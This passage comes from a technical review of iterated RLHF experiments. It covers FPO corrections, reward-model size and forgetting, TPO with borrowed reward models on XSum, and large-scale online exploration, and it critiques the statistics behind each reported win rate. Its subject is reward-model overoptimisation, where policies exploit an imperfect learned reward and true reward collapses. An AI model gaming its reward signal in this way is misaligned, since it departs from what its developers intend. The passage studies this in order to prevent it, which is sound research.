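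This comparison heavily favours FPO because the correction contains the true reward. With the paper's settings, the corrected objective at the ideal response is 1.2 times the true reward minus 0.2 times the reward model's score, apart from a small penalty for large numbers. The policy therefore trains mostly on the true reward, which a real learner doesn't have. The experiment still shows that standard training can collapse when the reward model is too simple, even with a new label after every update.

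### Too small or too forgetful

A second experiment by Gauthier and colleagues helps show when collapse happens. The true reward again has a single peak, now in ten dimensions, and the reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The policy takes 15 training steps in each of 4,000 iterations. Each iteration adds five labelled responses, and the reward model trains on the latest 50. Standard training first moved towards the best response and then drifted away.

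Two changes largely prevented this across five random seeds. One was using a larger reward model, with 256 units per layer instead of 32, which raises the parameter count from about 1,400 to 69,000. The other was training the small reward model on every response collected so far. Training it on only the latest 500 responses, which covers 100 iterations, did not work reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues emphasise that collapse is likely when the reward model lacks the capacity to represent the true reward. But once the small network kept all its data, it guided the policy close to the best response, so forgetting must have caused much of the failure. The misspecification bounds, with their linear term, cover a reward model that is too simple, but none of the regret theorems covers one that discards most of its data without keeping a summary.

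The result agrees, in a very different setting, with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooled labels work best. It also suggests that pooling matters more in longer runs. Over four iterations, retraining on only the newest labels was worse than pooling but still far better than not retraining.

### A small test with a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also ran a language-model experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. It ran for 500 iterations, each with one prompt. The policy generated eight short candidate answers, the reward model picked one, and the policy trained to imitate it. The chosen answer then received a label comparing it with an answer from a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward model was a small pretrained network in which only the last layer kept learning.

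Besides the correction that uses the true reward, the experiments included a "lookahead" version that doesn't need it. This version assumes that if the latest reward-model update lowered a response's advantage over another, the reward model was probably overrating that response before. Its estimate of the reward model's error had the same sign as the real error about 93% of the time.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the final policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods:

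| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the true reward, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the true reward, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Developers could use only the lookahead version, and its advantage is uncertain. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Its win rate is 52.5% if ties count as half a win. These tests also account only for chance in which questions were chosen. Each method was trained only once, and another random seed could have changed the result.

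The true reward in this experiment was the per-token log probability of a response under the frozen starting model. A correction based on it favours responses that have high probability under the starting model, much as a KL penalty would. FPO with the true reward may therefore have won partly by staying closer to a model that already answered reasonably well. Comparing it with the starting model would help to settle this. The win rates compare only final policies, so they don't show whether standard training collapsed or improved less.

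### Borrowed reward models over three iterations

TPO, a method by Huang and colleagues, learns with the help of existing reward models. Its early gains should last because the learner stops using those models once it outperforms them. Huang and colleagues tested the practical version on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was T5-small, which has 80 million parameters, and a reward model based on Llama 3 8B simulated human preferences.

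The learner had four sources. Two were formulas that score a summary by its similarity to an expert's version: ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meanings. The other two were larger T5 models, with 250 and 770 million parameters, whose probability for a summary served as its score. Huang and colleagues trained the policy with DPO for three iterations and compared it with three alternatives. These are TPO's win rates, with 95% intervals from three random seeds:

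| Iteration | Against learning without sources | Against always using the worst source (ROUGE) | Against always using the best source (T5-large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1 ± 1.2% | 53.1 ± 1.1% | 49.5 ± 0.9% |
| 2 | 53.3 ± 1.6% | 54.5 ± 1.3% | 49.1 ± 0.4% |
| 3 | 54.0 ± 1.2% | 53.3 ± 1.5% | 50.6 ± 0.3% |

The order of events fits the theory. TPO was slightly behind the best source at first, while it was still identifying that source. The sources' win rates against the learning policy fell throughout. In the third iteration, TPO returned to ordinary online learning and moved ahead of the policy that always used T5-large.

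The differences are small. A win rate of 54% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.16 under the Bradley-Terry model. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of how much results vary. If the intervals use the usual multiplier of 1.96, they should be about 2.2 times as wide, because the correct multiplier for three observations is 4.30. The final win rate against learning without sources would then be 51.4–56.6%, still clearly above 50%, but the win rate against the best source would be 49.9–51.3%, which includes 50%. It would also be unclear whether the advantage over learning without sources grew from the first iteration to the third.

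The alternatives that always use one source are also stronger than they sound, because they use the source only to recommend responses. The simulated labeller still compares these responses, and the policy still learns from the labels. In the theorem, by contrast, a learner that always uses a flawed source repeats the same loss in every round. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a learner gains by dropping a source that would otherwise cause this repeated loss.

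The borrowed reward models gave a modest advantage that remained after three iterations. Learning without sources might catch up with more iterations. The theory predicts this, since both learners should eventually come close to the best policy. The advantage would then be fewer poor responses along the way, which final win rates don't measure.

### Online exploration with 200,000 prompts

Asghari and colleagues ran much larger experiments, with 9-billion-parameter policies and 200,000 training prompts. They report that earlier online methods "tank" after some number of batches, meaning their win rate against the starting model drops sharply. Developers can return to a policy from before the drop or use a lower learning rate to delay it, but both gave worse results than the team's own solution.

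That solution is a small change to the policy update. For a response Y that the reward model expects to beat another response with probability p, the update is proportional to

$$\Big(p-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(Y\mid x),$$

together with a KL penalty. Without ε, the two responses in a pair get exactly opposite signals. If p is 0.9, training pushes the better response up with a strength of 0.4 and the worse one down with a strength of 0.4. A small positive ε, which the team calls an "affirmative nudge", strengthens the upward push and weakens the downward one. This may work for the same reason as the imitation term in RPO, which keeps training from lowering the probability of familiar responses too far.

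Unstable training, rather than overoptimisation in the strict sense, may have caused the drop in win rate. The drop shows that the true reward fell, but overoptimisation also requires the reward model's score to keep rising or hold steady, and unstable training could lower both. The success of such a simple change to the update suggests that instability was at least part of the problem.

The team's best method trains several small networks on top of the reward model and uses their disagreement to pick the most uncertain pairs for comparison. The policy trains on ordinary reward estimates. The design is therefore closer to Xiong and colleagues' pairing of a main policy with an exploratory one than to XPO, which builds optimism into the policy.

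A separate reward model was important too. Asghari and colleagues also trained policies directly on the labels, and the best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online method. DPO is equivalent to fitting a separate reward model only if the policy and reward classes match and training reaches the exact optimum, and these assumptions don't hold for real networks. A reward model can also score new, unlabelled responses, which the team's method does in every update.

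The tenfold saving in labels comes from a comparison using up to 200,000 labels. The abstract also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with online training on a million labels matching offline training on a billion. That projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset in the comparison. If the online method levelled off earlier, as Wolf and colleagues' much smaller models did, the saving would be far smaller.

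### When gains persisted, levelled off or reversed

Early gains in true reward reversed when the policy trained for too long on one reward model, when it continued from an already overoptimised policy, and when a small reward model forgot old data. True reward levelled off in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, even though they pooled all labels and restarted the policy each time. It kept improving, or at least stayed high, in the simulated problem with a larger reward model or a full data history, and in the 9-billion-parameter runs with the affirmative nudge.

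The 9-billion-parameter runs seem to contradict the advice to pool all labels, because Asghari and colleagues update the reward model on each new batch instead of refitting it to the whole history. One possible reason is that their reward model is larger and can retain more of what it has learned. Another is that their policy changes slowly relative to the flow of labels, which leaves more time to correct the reward model's errors. They took about two policy steps for every 64 labels, or 0.03 per label, while Wolf and colleagues took about six for each newly labelled prompt and the ten-dimensional simulation used three per labelled response. This comparison is rough because the steps differ in size.

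The KL penalty in the 9-billion-parameter runs has a similar effect. It keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions, not to the original model. Over a long run, the policy can therefore end up any distance from the original model, but it moves there slowly. Regret bounds that assume a fixed reference policy don't cover this objective.

In all of these repeated-training experiments, a fixed model supplied the labels, and the same model or a similar one was usually also used to judge whether the policy had improved. Only the TruthfulQA comparison used an unrelated judge. Gains that lasted in these experiments could still reverse with human labellers if the simulated labeller and the policy share errors that people would notice.
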